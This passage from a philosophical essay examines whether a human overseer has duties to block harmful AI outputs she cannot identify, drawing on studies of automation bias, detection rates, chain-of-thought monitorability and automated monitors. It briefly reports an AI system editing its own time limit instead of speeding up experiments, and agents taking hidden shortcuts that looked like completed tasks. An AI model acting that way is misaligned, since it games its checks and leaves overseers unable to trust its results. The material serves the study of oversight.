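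Andrić agrees that this is a good answer to Carlson, who didn't make clear which version he meant, but thinks objective consequentialists can accept the list. The duties on it do have something in common, since each act is there because its consequences are better than those of any alternative. The theory's general formula explains what makes acts obligatory and doesn't add a duty to obey the formula. The novice's only duty in the game is to play the winning moves. She may complain that she doesn't know *which* moves those are, but she is still able to play them.

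Someone might object that people ought to do what they ought to do, and that the novice can't do this because she can't identify the act she ought to perform. Andrić replies that the objection relies on an ambiguity. If she ought to play certain moves, then trivially she ought to play those moves, but it isn't trivially true that she ought to play them *as* the moves she ought to play. Objective consequentialists usually deny that people should always aim to produce good consequences, and they can easily deny this further claim too.

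Carlson points out that, given Howard-Snyder's condition, nobody would have any duties if a person ought to do something only when she could do it under *every* description. This is because every act has some description under which the agent couldn't perform it. An overseer who has read in the fault log that answer 62 garbles a dose can block it, but she couldn't do so if we asked her to "block the answer to the patient with the most grandchildren", even if that is the same answer. To show that she has no duty, a critic must therefore explain why her inability under one description matters when she can perform the act under another.

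Andrić's defence answers the charge that objectivism demands the impossible, but it also implies that if an article explaining how to cure AIDS would have the best consequences, you ought to press the particular series of keys that would spell it out, even though you can't "write the article". Many people will find this duty no easier to believe in than a duty to write the cure. They can't call it impossible, however, so they need another objection to a duty that nobody could identify. Andrić thinks there is one, and says in a footnote that not knowing which act is obligatory is "ultimately fatal" to objective consequentialism. Qizilbash (1999), in a comment on Howard-Snyder's article, likewise argues that limiting the theory to acts people can perform doesn't protect it from every argument based on "ought implies can".

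Prospectivists should be careful about using such arguments. Qizilbash thinks the arguments also cause trouble for consequentialist theories that tie duty to what the agent believes or has evidence for, and Howard-Snyder allows that the difficulty she raises may also apply to those theories. If the calculation is too complicated, a person may be no more able to identify the act with the highest expected value than the act with the best consequences. The clinic's overseer can do the calculation, but someone who had to weigh thousands of connected outputs in a few seconds might not be able to.

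### Three descriptions of what the overseer does

Andrić extends the defence to theories based on rights. Suppose you open a door and injure someone behind it, though all your evidence indicated that nobody would get hurt. A rights theorist can say that you had a duty not to open the door. But Andrić thinks the theorist can't say that you had a duty not to injure that person, because you didn't know that leaving the door shut was the way to avoid it.

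Unlike the person at the door, the overseer knows about the danger and one way to prevent it. So whether her ignorance makes her unable to act depends on how we describe what she is supposed to do.

| What she is supposed to do | How she would do it | Does she know how? |
|---|---|---|
| Block answer 62 | Press the button beside it | Yes |
| Block the harmful answer and pass the other ninety-nine | Block number 62 alone | No, and a random pick succeeds one time in a hundred |
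| Ensure that no harmful answer reaches a patient | Block all hundred answers | Yes |

She can block answer 62 as easily as any other answer. An objectivist who follows Andrić can therefore say that blocking it was her duty all along. A prospectivist will disagree, but can't argue that she was unable to block it.

The overseer can't sort the harmful answer from the harmless ones, at least in Schwarz's transparent sense. If duties require transparent ability, she has no duty to sort the batch, as long as the task is described in those words. If they require only effective ability, her ignorance doesn't remove even this duty.

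She can still keep the harmful answer from reaching a patient by blocking the whole batch, and because she knows this, she has the epistemic ability that Duijf and colleagues describe. Similarly, a grocer who hears that one jar in a crate contains broken glass can take that jar off sale by removing the whole crate. If he left it on sale, nobody would accept the excuse that he didn't know which jar it was.

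Line 2 of the argument is therefore true only if "block the harmful answer" means blocking it *and letting the rest through*. On that reading, the argument shows at most that the overseer has no duty to separate the harmful answer from the harmless ones. She could still have a duty to block the harmful answer, because she can do that by blocking everything.

An overseer is able to block everything even when the drawbacks are too great to justify it, as they are in the milder version of the clinic's case. A critic might reply that such drawbacks rule it out as a serious option. But someone who could stop a small leak by shutting off a town's water supply is able to stop the leak, even if doing so would be wrong. The overseer likewise has a choice despite her ignorance, but this doesn't settle when blocking everything is justified.

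However, blocking everything doesn't always protect people. If the overseer can't tell the correct dosing instructions from the lethal ones, she can stop the lethal ones by blocking both sets, but the patient will then die without the correct ones. She knows how to stop the harmful output but not how to save the patient, so on the transparent reading a duty to save him would require more than she can do.

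Her ignorance also matters more if the clinic limits how many answers she can block. If she can block only ten of the hundred, her chance of stopping number 62 is at best one in ten, which is far from "very likely". Neither the limit nor her ignorance alone would make her unable to stop it, because she could block the harmful answer if she knew which it was, and she could block all hundred if there were no limit. The clinic can therefore restore her ability to stop it by removing the limit, even if nobody can tell her which answer is harmful.

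## How well can overseers tell harmful AI outputs from harmless ones?

The second line of the argument in the overseer's defense is that she cannot know which outputs are harmful. This is true by stipulation in the clinic case. Most of the people researchers have tested can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones better than chance, and they do best when they have something to check the output against.

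### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people tell things apart, such as faint sounds from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies it to monitoring. An overseer's hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that she blocks, and her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that she blocks.

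Neither rate means much without the other. If the clinic's overseer blocks all hundred answers, her hit rate is 100 percent, but so is her false-alarm rate. If she blocks ten answers at random, both rates will average 10 percent. In either case, a blocked answer is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random from the hundred. So an overseer "cannot tell" harmful outputs from harmless ones if, however many she blocks, her hit rate is no higher than her false-alarm rate.

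Researchers usually combine the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) into a single measure of discernment called d′ ("d prime"). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the overseer tells harmful outputs from harmless ones no better than chance.

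| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks half the outputs at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Very suspicious | 99% | 58% | 2.1 |
| Skilled | 95% | 1% | 4.0 |

The figures for the suspicious overseer come from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, which uses them to illustrate its measures. This overseer catches more errors than the skilled one but also stops more than half of the sound outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether an overseer who rejects a faulty output names the actual fault, since a suspicious overseer may reject the output without noticing what is wrong with it.

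### What people do with wrong advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets in which people judged cases with and without an AI system's recommendation. The 1,229 participants made 41,809 choices between two answers. Some were doctors looking for skin cancer or for lesions during a colonoscopy. Others were lay people judging deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews or the chance that an offender would be rearrested.

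The AI systems were right 77 percent of the time. When people had first reached a different answer from the system's, they mostly kept their own, rejecting its advice in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong and 66 percent of the cases where it was right. They told wrong advice from right better than chance, but with a d′ of only about 0.4, where 0 is chance.

Those figures leave out the cases in which people and the system agreed from the start. The system was wrong in about 23 percent of all cases. In 13 percent, people had reached a different answer, but in the other 10 percent they had made the same mistake and so had no reason to reject the system's answer. If we assume, as Berger and colleagues do, that people keep an answer the system agrees with, their overall hit rate was about 0.80 × 13/23, or 45 percent. The system was right and people disagreed in 21 percent of cases, so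 their overall false-alarm rate was about 0.66 × 21/77, or 18 percent. These rates give a d′ of about 0.8. An overseer with these rates would miss more than half of the system's errors, but she would still tell errors from correct answers clearly better than chance, mostly because she had worked out her own answer.

These averages combine very different results from different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews without help were right 51 percent of the time, little better than chance. People judging whether a book review was favourable were right 88 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI system. Some datasets also included versions in which the system explained its recommendations, adding another 50,390 choices. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in how well people told right advice from wrong when given explanations.

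Experts can do badly in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These results may understate how often the radiologists noticed a problem, since they could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

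The experiment shows automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The evidence was still in the mammogram, and more experienced colleagues made better use of it, so the figure of 19.8 percent does not measure how much these radiologists were able to see. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may have missed something she could have found out.

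A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 suggests that training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for doctors who received error-free recommendations.

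The first of those averages combines cases with sound advice and cases with faulty advice. If the doctors who received errors did as well as the others on their three cases with sound advice, they must have been right in about 62 percent of the cases with faulty advice. That would be a serious decline, but faulty advice would usually not have prevented a correct diagnosis. Some of these doctors will not have read the advice, so the figure does not measure how often they recognized that it was faulty.

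Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three cases out of six. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A red light gives a doctor a reason to doubt a particular recommendation that she might not have had otherwise, though it doesn't make her better at diagnosis.

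Berger and colleagues recombined their data to examine another possible remedy, in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. This raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with showing people the advice and letting them decide. But the gain came from people accepting more correct advice. When the system was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person also rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who had disagreed and then seen the advice. The method may suit a hospital that wants more correct diagnoses overall, but it is a poor choice for an overseer whose main task is to stop the system's mistakes.

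### Errors that a reader can check

Overseers can identify harmful outputs much more easily when those outputs conflict with other information they have. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a language model that general cardiologists used to assess patients. The cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up) in 6.5 percent of its responses. Doctors overseeing the model identified most of its hallucinations, and using the doctors and the model together led to fewer errors overall.

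Many of the hallucinations were mild. In one, AMIE reported that a heart scan had found an abnormality of the left ventricle, which nobody had explicitly recorded. A cardiologist can catch this error by reading the record. The 6.5 percent comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they overlooked. Even so, the second line of the argument is false for an overseer who can compare a claim with the record it is supposed to summarise. The clinic's overseer might catch an answer that gets a patient's age wrong but miss one that recommends a dangerous combination of rare drugs.

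AI agents make such checking harder because they carry out a task in many steps, using other software, and the fault may lie in a step that nobody sees. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The paper also cites Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, and someone who read only the final results would not have known this.

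Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and stop looking for failures. Improving a system may therefore reduce both the number of harmful outputs and the share of them that its overseer catches. In the laboratory, anyone with time to examine the records could still find the faults, so an overseer's ability to identify harmful outputs depends partly on how much time her employer gives her.

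### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may hope to find warnings there. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect what she is looking for, such as an intention to deceive. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier work showing that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because the model leaves out factors that mattered.

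Researchers have tested faithfulness in two main ways. The first is to change the model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. The second is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

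*Lie to Me* summarises a study that gave hints of this second kind to three early reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. They were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but the study used only hints that invited flattery, on a single set of exam questions. Other researchers found that monitorability varied sharply between families of models. Later work makes it even harder to give one figure for how far an overseer can rely on written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that faithfulness depends on how a cue reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that what open-weight models write while thinking diverges from what they write in their answers, so an overseer who sees only the answers may miss something the model wrote while thinking.

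Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 article by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, arguing that written reasoning may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". A model may also have reasoned faithfully without mentioning a hint, according to a 2026 conference paper listed in the references of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). Requiring separate evidence for the two, as that title does, is a sensible rule for overseers. An overseer wants to know whether reading the reasoning raises her hit rate by more than it raises her false-alarm rate, which a faithfulness score does not measure.

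Suppose that 1 percent of a model's outputs are harmful, and that its written reasoning reveals the harm for 40 percent of harmful outputs and never indicates harm for harmless ones. An overseer who finds a sign of harm in the reasoning can be sure the output is harmful. If she finds none, the chance of harm falls only from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. Reading the reasoning would therefore let her catch some harmful outputs, but it would give her little reason to trust the others.

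Results differ so much between models that measurements on the early reasoning models are a poor guide to those in use at the end of 2026. Some newer designs may also leave overseers less reasoning to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a report in Fortune that the architecture of OpenAI's Astra model had alarmed safety experts, who worried it would make models harder to control. It also cites research on training models to reason in a "continuous latent space", in which they pass strings of numbers between steps instead of words, so an overseer cannot read the reasoning as she would read a page of text.

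Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its internal states. They sometimes train a probe, a small program that uses these states to predict something such as whether the model's answer is correct. For an overseer, a probe is another test with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and someone has to measure both on outputs already known to be harmful or harmless. A probe could help the clinic if specialists can identify dangerous answers given a week but the overseer has only a minute to check each one. If nobody can identify them even later, the clinic can't find out how well the probe works.

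### When people know about the fault

Better information does not always change what overseers do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people who knew that their AI system discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each. About a third decided without AI help. The rest saw grades from either a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which took them into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

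Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time even when the grades were two points apart. But the grades still influenced them. People who decided without help tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory system tended to favour men. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

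Money may explain part of this, because participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. People in a hiring study described in *BiasLab* (2026) followed a racially biased AI system much more closely, choosing the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. People without its advice chose equally across groups.

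The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about the bias, so an argument that excuses overseers for their ignorance would not apply to them. They were also free to ignore the grades. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and the professionals had two of them, causal power and at least some epistemic access. Their self-control is harder to judge, but the interviews suggest that some lacked the fourth, fitting intentions, because they did not see it as their job to challenge their employer.

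Sterz and colleagues make epistemic access a condition of both moral responsibility and effective oversight, so on their account, the clinic's overseer would not be responsible for failing to separate number 62 from the rest. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees but leave open how much is enough for a given setting. A hit rate of 45 percent might be acceptable for an overseer removing dull film recommendations but would be alarming for one looking for lethal doses.

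Sterz and colleagues also recognise that overseers can lose epistemic access through their own habits. After a long period without errors, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues suggest may be a failure of self-control or of intentions. It may help to let overseers reach their own judgement before they see the system's output. This fits the results of Berger and colleagues, who found that much of their participants' discernment came from answers the participants had already worked out.

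People's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to what they could have known. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI system left only four, two or one of them available. People with a single available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, and also rated their own knowledge lower. Those with two, four or six felt about equally responsible. Yet in the last emergency every action led to a crash, including some that looked plausible, so having more choices could not have helped.

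### Knowing the rate but not the case

The second line of the argument is false for errors that an overseer can check against a record, as the cardiologists did. It is close to true where people have little evidence to judge by, as with the fake hotel reviews. Most of the evidence falls between these extremes. An overseer who flags 45 percent of harmful outputs and 18 percent of harmless ones rarely *knows* that an output is harmful, but she often has some reason to suspect it. Counting her as someone who "cannot know" requires the strictest form of the access principle, on which good reason to believe is not enough.

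Some overseers can learn how often a system does harm without being able to tell which outputs are harmful, as is often the case with discrimination. *BiasLab* cites research by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening résumés favoured names associated with White people in 85 percent of cases. A recruiter who sees one of these models rank two applicants cannot tell from the ranking whether the names mattered, because the higher-ranked applicant may have been better qualified. Someone who compares many matched résumés can see the pattern.

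An overseer's own judgements can also reveal the rate when they are too unreliable to trust one at a time. If a share *p* of outputs is harmful, the share she flags will on average be *q* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Rearranging this gives

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

Suppose she flags 60 percent of harmful outputs and 40 percent of harmless ones. If she flags 4,200 outputs out of 10,000, the formula gives an estimate of (0.42 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40), or 10 percent harmful. Allowing for chance variation alone, the true rate could be between about 5 and 15 percent. If it is 10 percent, the probability that any particular flagged output is harmful is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.42, or about 14 percent. She can therefore use her flags to estimate how often the system produces harmful outputs, but they are very weak evidence about the output she is reading.

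This method works only if someone has measured the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates on similar outputs, since small errors in those rates would change the answer a lot. It also fails for an overseer who does no better than chance, because *H* and *F* are then equal and the formula divides by zero. That overseer needs other information, such as what happened to the people affected. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

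If the clinic followed up 1,000 patients and found that the system's answers had injured ten of them, it could estimate that between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent of such answers are dangerous. Its overseer still couldn't identify the next dangerous answer, but she would have the probability she needs to decide whether to approve or block the batch.

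## Which evidence counts, and can a duty be escaped by not looking?

The clinic's follow-up records might show how often the system's answers injure patients, but the overseer may never have opened them. Prospectivists, who think that the overseer's duty depends on her evidence, have to decide whether her evidence includes those records. They could define her evidence in at least four ways.

| Evidence that might determine her duty | How it could include the fault in answer 62 |
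|---|---|
| What she has taken into account | She has concluded from the fault log that the answer garbles a dose |
| What she has | She has read the two log entries that show this, but hasn't connected them |
| What she could get | The log is on her computer, unopened |
| What she should have got | She had good reason to open the log this morning and didn't |

An overseer who has read both entries without connecting them has the evidence but has not used it. She ought to block number 62 if everything she has read counts, but treat it like the other ninety-nine if only her conclusions count. Zimmerman originally counted all the evidence a person has, but changed his mind in response to an objection from Holly Smith.

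### A doctor who cannot do the sum

Smith describes a doctor, Harry, whose patient Renee has a moderately serious tremor. Harry can do nothing, prescribe treatment F, or prescribe treatment G. Each option might cure the tremor but might also leave Renee without the use of a foot or a hand, and Harry can't estimate the chances. Smith counts a cure as 10 and a continuing tremor as −10.

| Option | Possible injury | Value of the injury | Worst total |
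|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Loses the use of her right foot | −20 | −30 |
| Treatment F | Loses the use of her left hand | −100 | −110 |
| Treatment G | Loses the use of her right hand | −150 | −160 |

A reliable senior colleague then tells Harry that doing nothing does not have the greatest expectable value, but doesn't say which treatment does better. In a footnote, Smith gives figures the colleague might have in mind. Without treatment, Renee has a 20 percent chance of a cure and a 90 percent chance of losing the use of her foot, so doing nothing is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −24. Treatment F has a 90 percent chance of curing her and a 1 percent chance of causing her to lose the hand, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.

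Harry knows none of these figures, so he might pick the treatment that will probably cost Renee a hand. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would therefore do nothing, because that option has the least bad worst outcome. Yet Harry knows that doing nothing is wrong by the prospectivist's standard, just as Jill knew that giving drug B was wrong by the objectivist's. So if Jill's case refutes objectivism, Harry's case refutes prospectivism too. That would leave "minimax", the rule that one ought to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But a case about a doctor who knew even less would refute minimax in turn, so Smith doesn't recommend it either. She concludes that Zimmerman's form of argument is defective.

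An overseer could face the same problem with two batches and one minute to decide. She can release the first batch, release the second or hold both. The records she has read imply that releasing the first has an expected value of 50 and releasing the second −500, but she hasn't had time to work this out. She knows only that one batch is much riskier than the other, not which one. A colleague who has done the calculation phones to say that holding both is not the best option on her records, but the line goes dead before she can ask which batch to release. Picking one at random would have an expected value of −225, and holding both is worth 0. A careful person would hold both, although she would know that releasing one of the batches was the better choice on her records.

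When Zimmerman first considered people who can't discover which option is prospectively best, he said that they ought to choose it anyway, and admitted that this advice was unhelpful. Smith replies that prospectivism was attractive in Jill's case only because it could guide someone who lacked the facts. By 2014 Zimmerman had changed his view. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concedes that a conscientious Harry would do nothing, and he now counts only the evidence of which a person has "availed herself". Her duty depends on the justified degrees of belief she has actually formed, not on those she would be justified in forming but hasn't. If she has no view about the probabilities, some other rule applies.

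In the review, Harry's evidence settles the probabilities but he hasn't worked them out, so he resembles the overseer with two batches. In Smith's version, Harry never had the evidence, because his colleague withheld it. Spelman describes Zimmerman's change as replacing the evidence available to a person with the evidence she possesses. That would handle Smith's case but not the overseer's, because she possesses her records and still can't say what they support.

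Even the stricter revision may not be strict enough. An overseer might have a justified view about the risk of each of a thousand connected outputs without having added up the risks. Her degrees of belief would then favour one option, a colleague could tell her that it wasn't the cautious one, and she would be in the same position as Harry. Zimmerman could prevent this by saying that the total matters only once she has worked it out. But that comes close to making her duty depend on what she believes it to be, which he wants to avoid.

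### The patients of an inattentive overseer

Zimmerman's revision also makes duties depend on how much thought a person gives her evidence. Suppose two overseers read answer 62 on different days. One sees "grams" where the patient's record has "milligrams" and realises that the dose is dangerous. The other is distracted and draws no conclusion from the same words. If all the evidence they have counts, both ought to block the answer. On Zimmerman's revised view, only the first overseer has evidence that this particular answer is dangerous.

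This is why the cases of the biased jury and the forgotten loan of a book are such a problem for his account of rights. The reviewer points out that a prospectivist who counted all the jurors' evidence could say that a defendant who has proved his innocence has a right to be acquitted, whatever the jurors make of the proof. The revision rules out this answer. Its worst case is a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and sincerely believes that their misery doesn't matter. The older version allows that the prisoners have a right not to be treated this way, if evidence open to everyone shows that human suffering matters. Under the new version, they have that right only if the doctor appreciates the values behind it.

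Similarly, a clinic could reduce what it owed its patients by hiring overseers who don't think very hard. Zimmerman can reply that the inattentive overseer had a duty to concentrate, since even her unreflective beliefs supported doing so. This is true, but it makes her failure one of general inattention, whereas the patient's complaint is that she ought to have stopped a particular answer.

Kiesewetter's version of prospectivism can accommodate this complaint. He distinguishes what a person ought to do now from what she already has a duty to do later. A promise made on Monday to help someone on Friday is binding from Monday. In his view, a duty to act later depends on the evidence the person would have by then if she did everything she should in the meantime. Suppose the overseer starts reading at nine and has to decide about number 62 at ten. If reading properly would reveal the dangerous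 dose, she already has a duty at nine to block that answer at ten. She breaks this duty by wasting the hour, even if at ten she has no evidence that distinguishes that answer from the others.

This standard seems better than counting either all the evidence she has or only the evidence she has used. It doesn't require her to do an hour-long calculation instantly or excuse her for daydreaming. However, nobody can apply it without first settling how much checking she ought to do.

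### Duties just past the threshold

The example of the overseer with two batches suggests that evidence-relative duties are not always knowable. If all her evidence counts, she ought to release the first batch, but she can't find that out within the minute. The access principle, on which people have only the duties they can know about, would therefore rule out this duty, just as it rules out an objectivist's duty to block number 62. Counting only the evidence she has used would avoid the problem in this example, but a more general argument suggests that no choice of evidence makes duties knowable in every case.

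The argument comes from Timothy Williamson and concerns conditions that change by small degrees. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege*, illustrates it with the example of someone who only just feels cold. If she were very slightly warmer, she wouldn't feel cold, but she would still believe that she did, because nobody can detect such tiny differences. Her belief is true, but it could so easily have been false that it isn't knowledge. She therefore feels cold without being able to know it.

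Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, draws a similar conclusion about obligations. One of Hughes's examples is Asha, who ought to inject a patient with morphine because he is in extreme pain. If his pain fades very gradually, the argument goes as follows:

1. Whenever Asha is obliged to give the injection, she can know that she is.
2. If she can know this at one moment, she is still obliged a moment later, since otherwise her belief could too easily have been false.
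3. So if she is obliged at the start, she is still obliged at the end, when the patient is comfortable.

Line 3 is absurd, so line 1 or line 2 must be false. Hughes and Srinivasan both reject line 1. Hughes notes that Williamson applies the argument to precise conditions too, although some philosophers suspect it is a trick that depends on vague words like "extreme". Srinivasan adds that psychologists have found people to be mistaken about their own experience even after careful reflection, and that she often can't tell, however hard she thinks, how probable her own evidence makes something.

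Suppose the clinic's overseer counts a harmless answer as 1, an injury as −200 and a blocked answer as 0. Passing an answer with probability *p* of causing an injury is then worth (1 − *p*) − 200*p*, or 1 − 201*p*. She ought to pass the answer if *p* is below 1/201, about 0.5 percent, and block it if *p* is higher. Now suppose reports arriving during the day slowly raise the risk her evidence supports from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. At 0.51 percent she has an evidence-relative duty to block the next answer, but she can't know that she has it, because she can't tell evidence for 0.51 percent from evidence for 0.49 percent.

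A mistake at this point wouldn't matter much, since passing an answer with a 0.51 percent risk of harm means an expected loss of about 0.025, a fortieth of the value of a useful answer. Srinivasan also stresses that people can often know what a norm requires in ordinary circumstances. An overseer whose evidence clearly supports a risk of 1 percent can know that she ought to block the batch, but she can't find out, however careful she is, that number 62 is the harmful answer. Prospectivists can fairly claim that the duties they recognise are *more often* knowable than an objectivist's, but not that they are always knowable, so someone who insists on the strict access principle has to give up some evidence-relative duties too.

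Hughes concedes in a note that the argument doesn't rule out a weaker principle, that a person has only the obligations she is in a position to *believe* she has. But if Srinivasan is right that people can blamelessly violate any norm, including one based on their own evidence, prospectivists lose a further advantage over objectivists. They too must admit that a careful person can sometimes do wrong without deserving blame, as objectivists say of the man who leaves with somebody else's jacket.

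### When somebody else has the evidence

Much of the information about an AI system never reaches its overseer. The developer has test results, an automated monitor may have scored each answer, and the system's internal states may differ between dangerous and safe answers. Kiesewetter holds that a person's evidence consists of propositions mentally available to her, such as those she knows. On this view, none of this material is part of the overseer's evidence until she learns of it, although she may have a duty to ask for it.

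The developer might refuse to share what it knows. Kiesewetter discusses a similar case, "Jackass", in which Jill asks her colleague Jack which drug will cure her patient. Jack knows but only shrugs, so a conscientious Jill will give the safe drug. The case is a problem for Zimmerman's 2014 account of advice, according to which Jill is asking what she would be obliged to do if she and Jack both did everything they ought to in the meantime. Jack would then tell her which drug was the cure, and she would be obliged to give it. So even after he shrugs, she can be certain that giving the safe drug is the wrong answer to her question. Kiesewetter's remedy is to suppose only that Jill herself does everything she ought to.

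An overseer who has asked for the test results is in Jill's position. If the developer refuses to share them, the results don't affect what she ought to do with today's batch, though the refusal may give her some reason to suspect that they are bad. The developer may be failing in a duty of its own, but counting its evidence as hers would make her responsible for using information she has tried and failed to get.

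Whether a monitor's scores reach an overseer can matter a great deal. Suppose each answer has a separate 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and the monitor flags 80 percent of dangerous answers and 2 percent of safe ones. A flagged answer then has about a 29 percent chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one about 0.2 percent.

| What she knows about an answer | Chance that it is dangerous | Expected value of passing it | What she ought to do |
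|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the monitor | 1% | −1.01 | Block it |
| The monitor flagged it | 29% | −57 | Block it |
| The monitor did not flag it | 0.2% | 0.59 | Pass it |

An overseer who can see the flags ought to block about three answers in a hundred. If the flags appear only on a screen at the developer's office, she ought to block every answer, because she has the same evidence about each one. She also needs to know roughly how reliable the monitor is, because a flag that nobody has explained to her is only weak evidence.

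Information inside the AI system is usually harder to reach. Even if certain numbers in its internal states always differ when an answer is dangerous, they are no more use to the overseer than a warning in a language she can't read. A probe that turned them into a score would give her evidence if someone had measured how often the score was right. She could also ask the system whether an answer is dangerous, and its reply would be evidence if someone had measured how often such replies were right.

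### When the doubt is moral

An overseer may know exactly what an answer will do but not whether sending it is wrong. For example, an answer might persuade a frightened patient to have a useful operation by leaving out a true but alarming statistic. The overseer may wonder whether leaving it out is kind or wrongs the patient.

Zimmerman treats doubt about values much like doubt about facts. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with another version of Jill's case. She can provide a complete cure either by killing a dog or by destroying the last specimens of an unremarkable lichen. Her guru tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance, but won't say which. A conscientious Jill would give the partial cure, which sacrifices nothing. The overseer might likewise hold back the answer and ask for advice, if the patient can wait.

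If she sends it, her moral ignorance may not excuse her the way ignorance of the facts would. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017) imagine an employer, Ayn, who knows how her demands affect her workers but sees nothing wrong with exploiting them. They think she can deserve blame because she fails to respond to what matters morally, whether or not she thinks of it in moral terms. Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), also thinks that false moral beliefs don't excuse wrong actions. Gideon Rosen, by contrast, thinks it is unfair to blame people for acting on moral beliefs they aren't to blame for holding. If Alvarez and Littlejohn are right, an overseer who failed to notice the missing statistic has a better excuse than one who noticed it was missing and saw nothing wrong with misleading patients.

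### The burnt will

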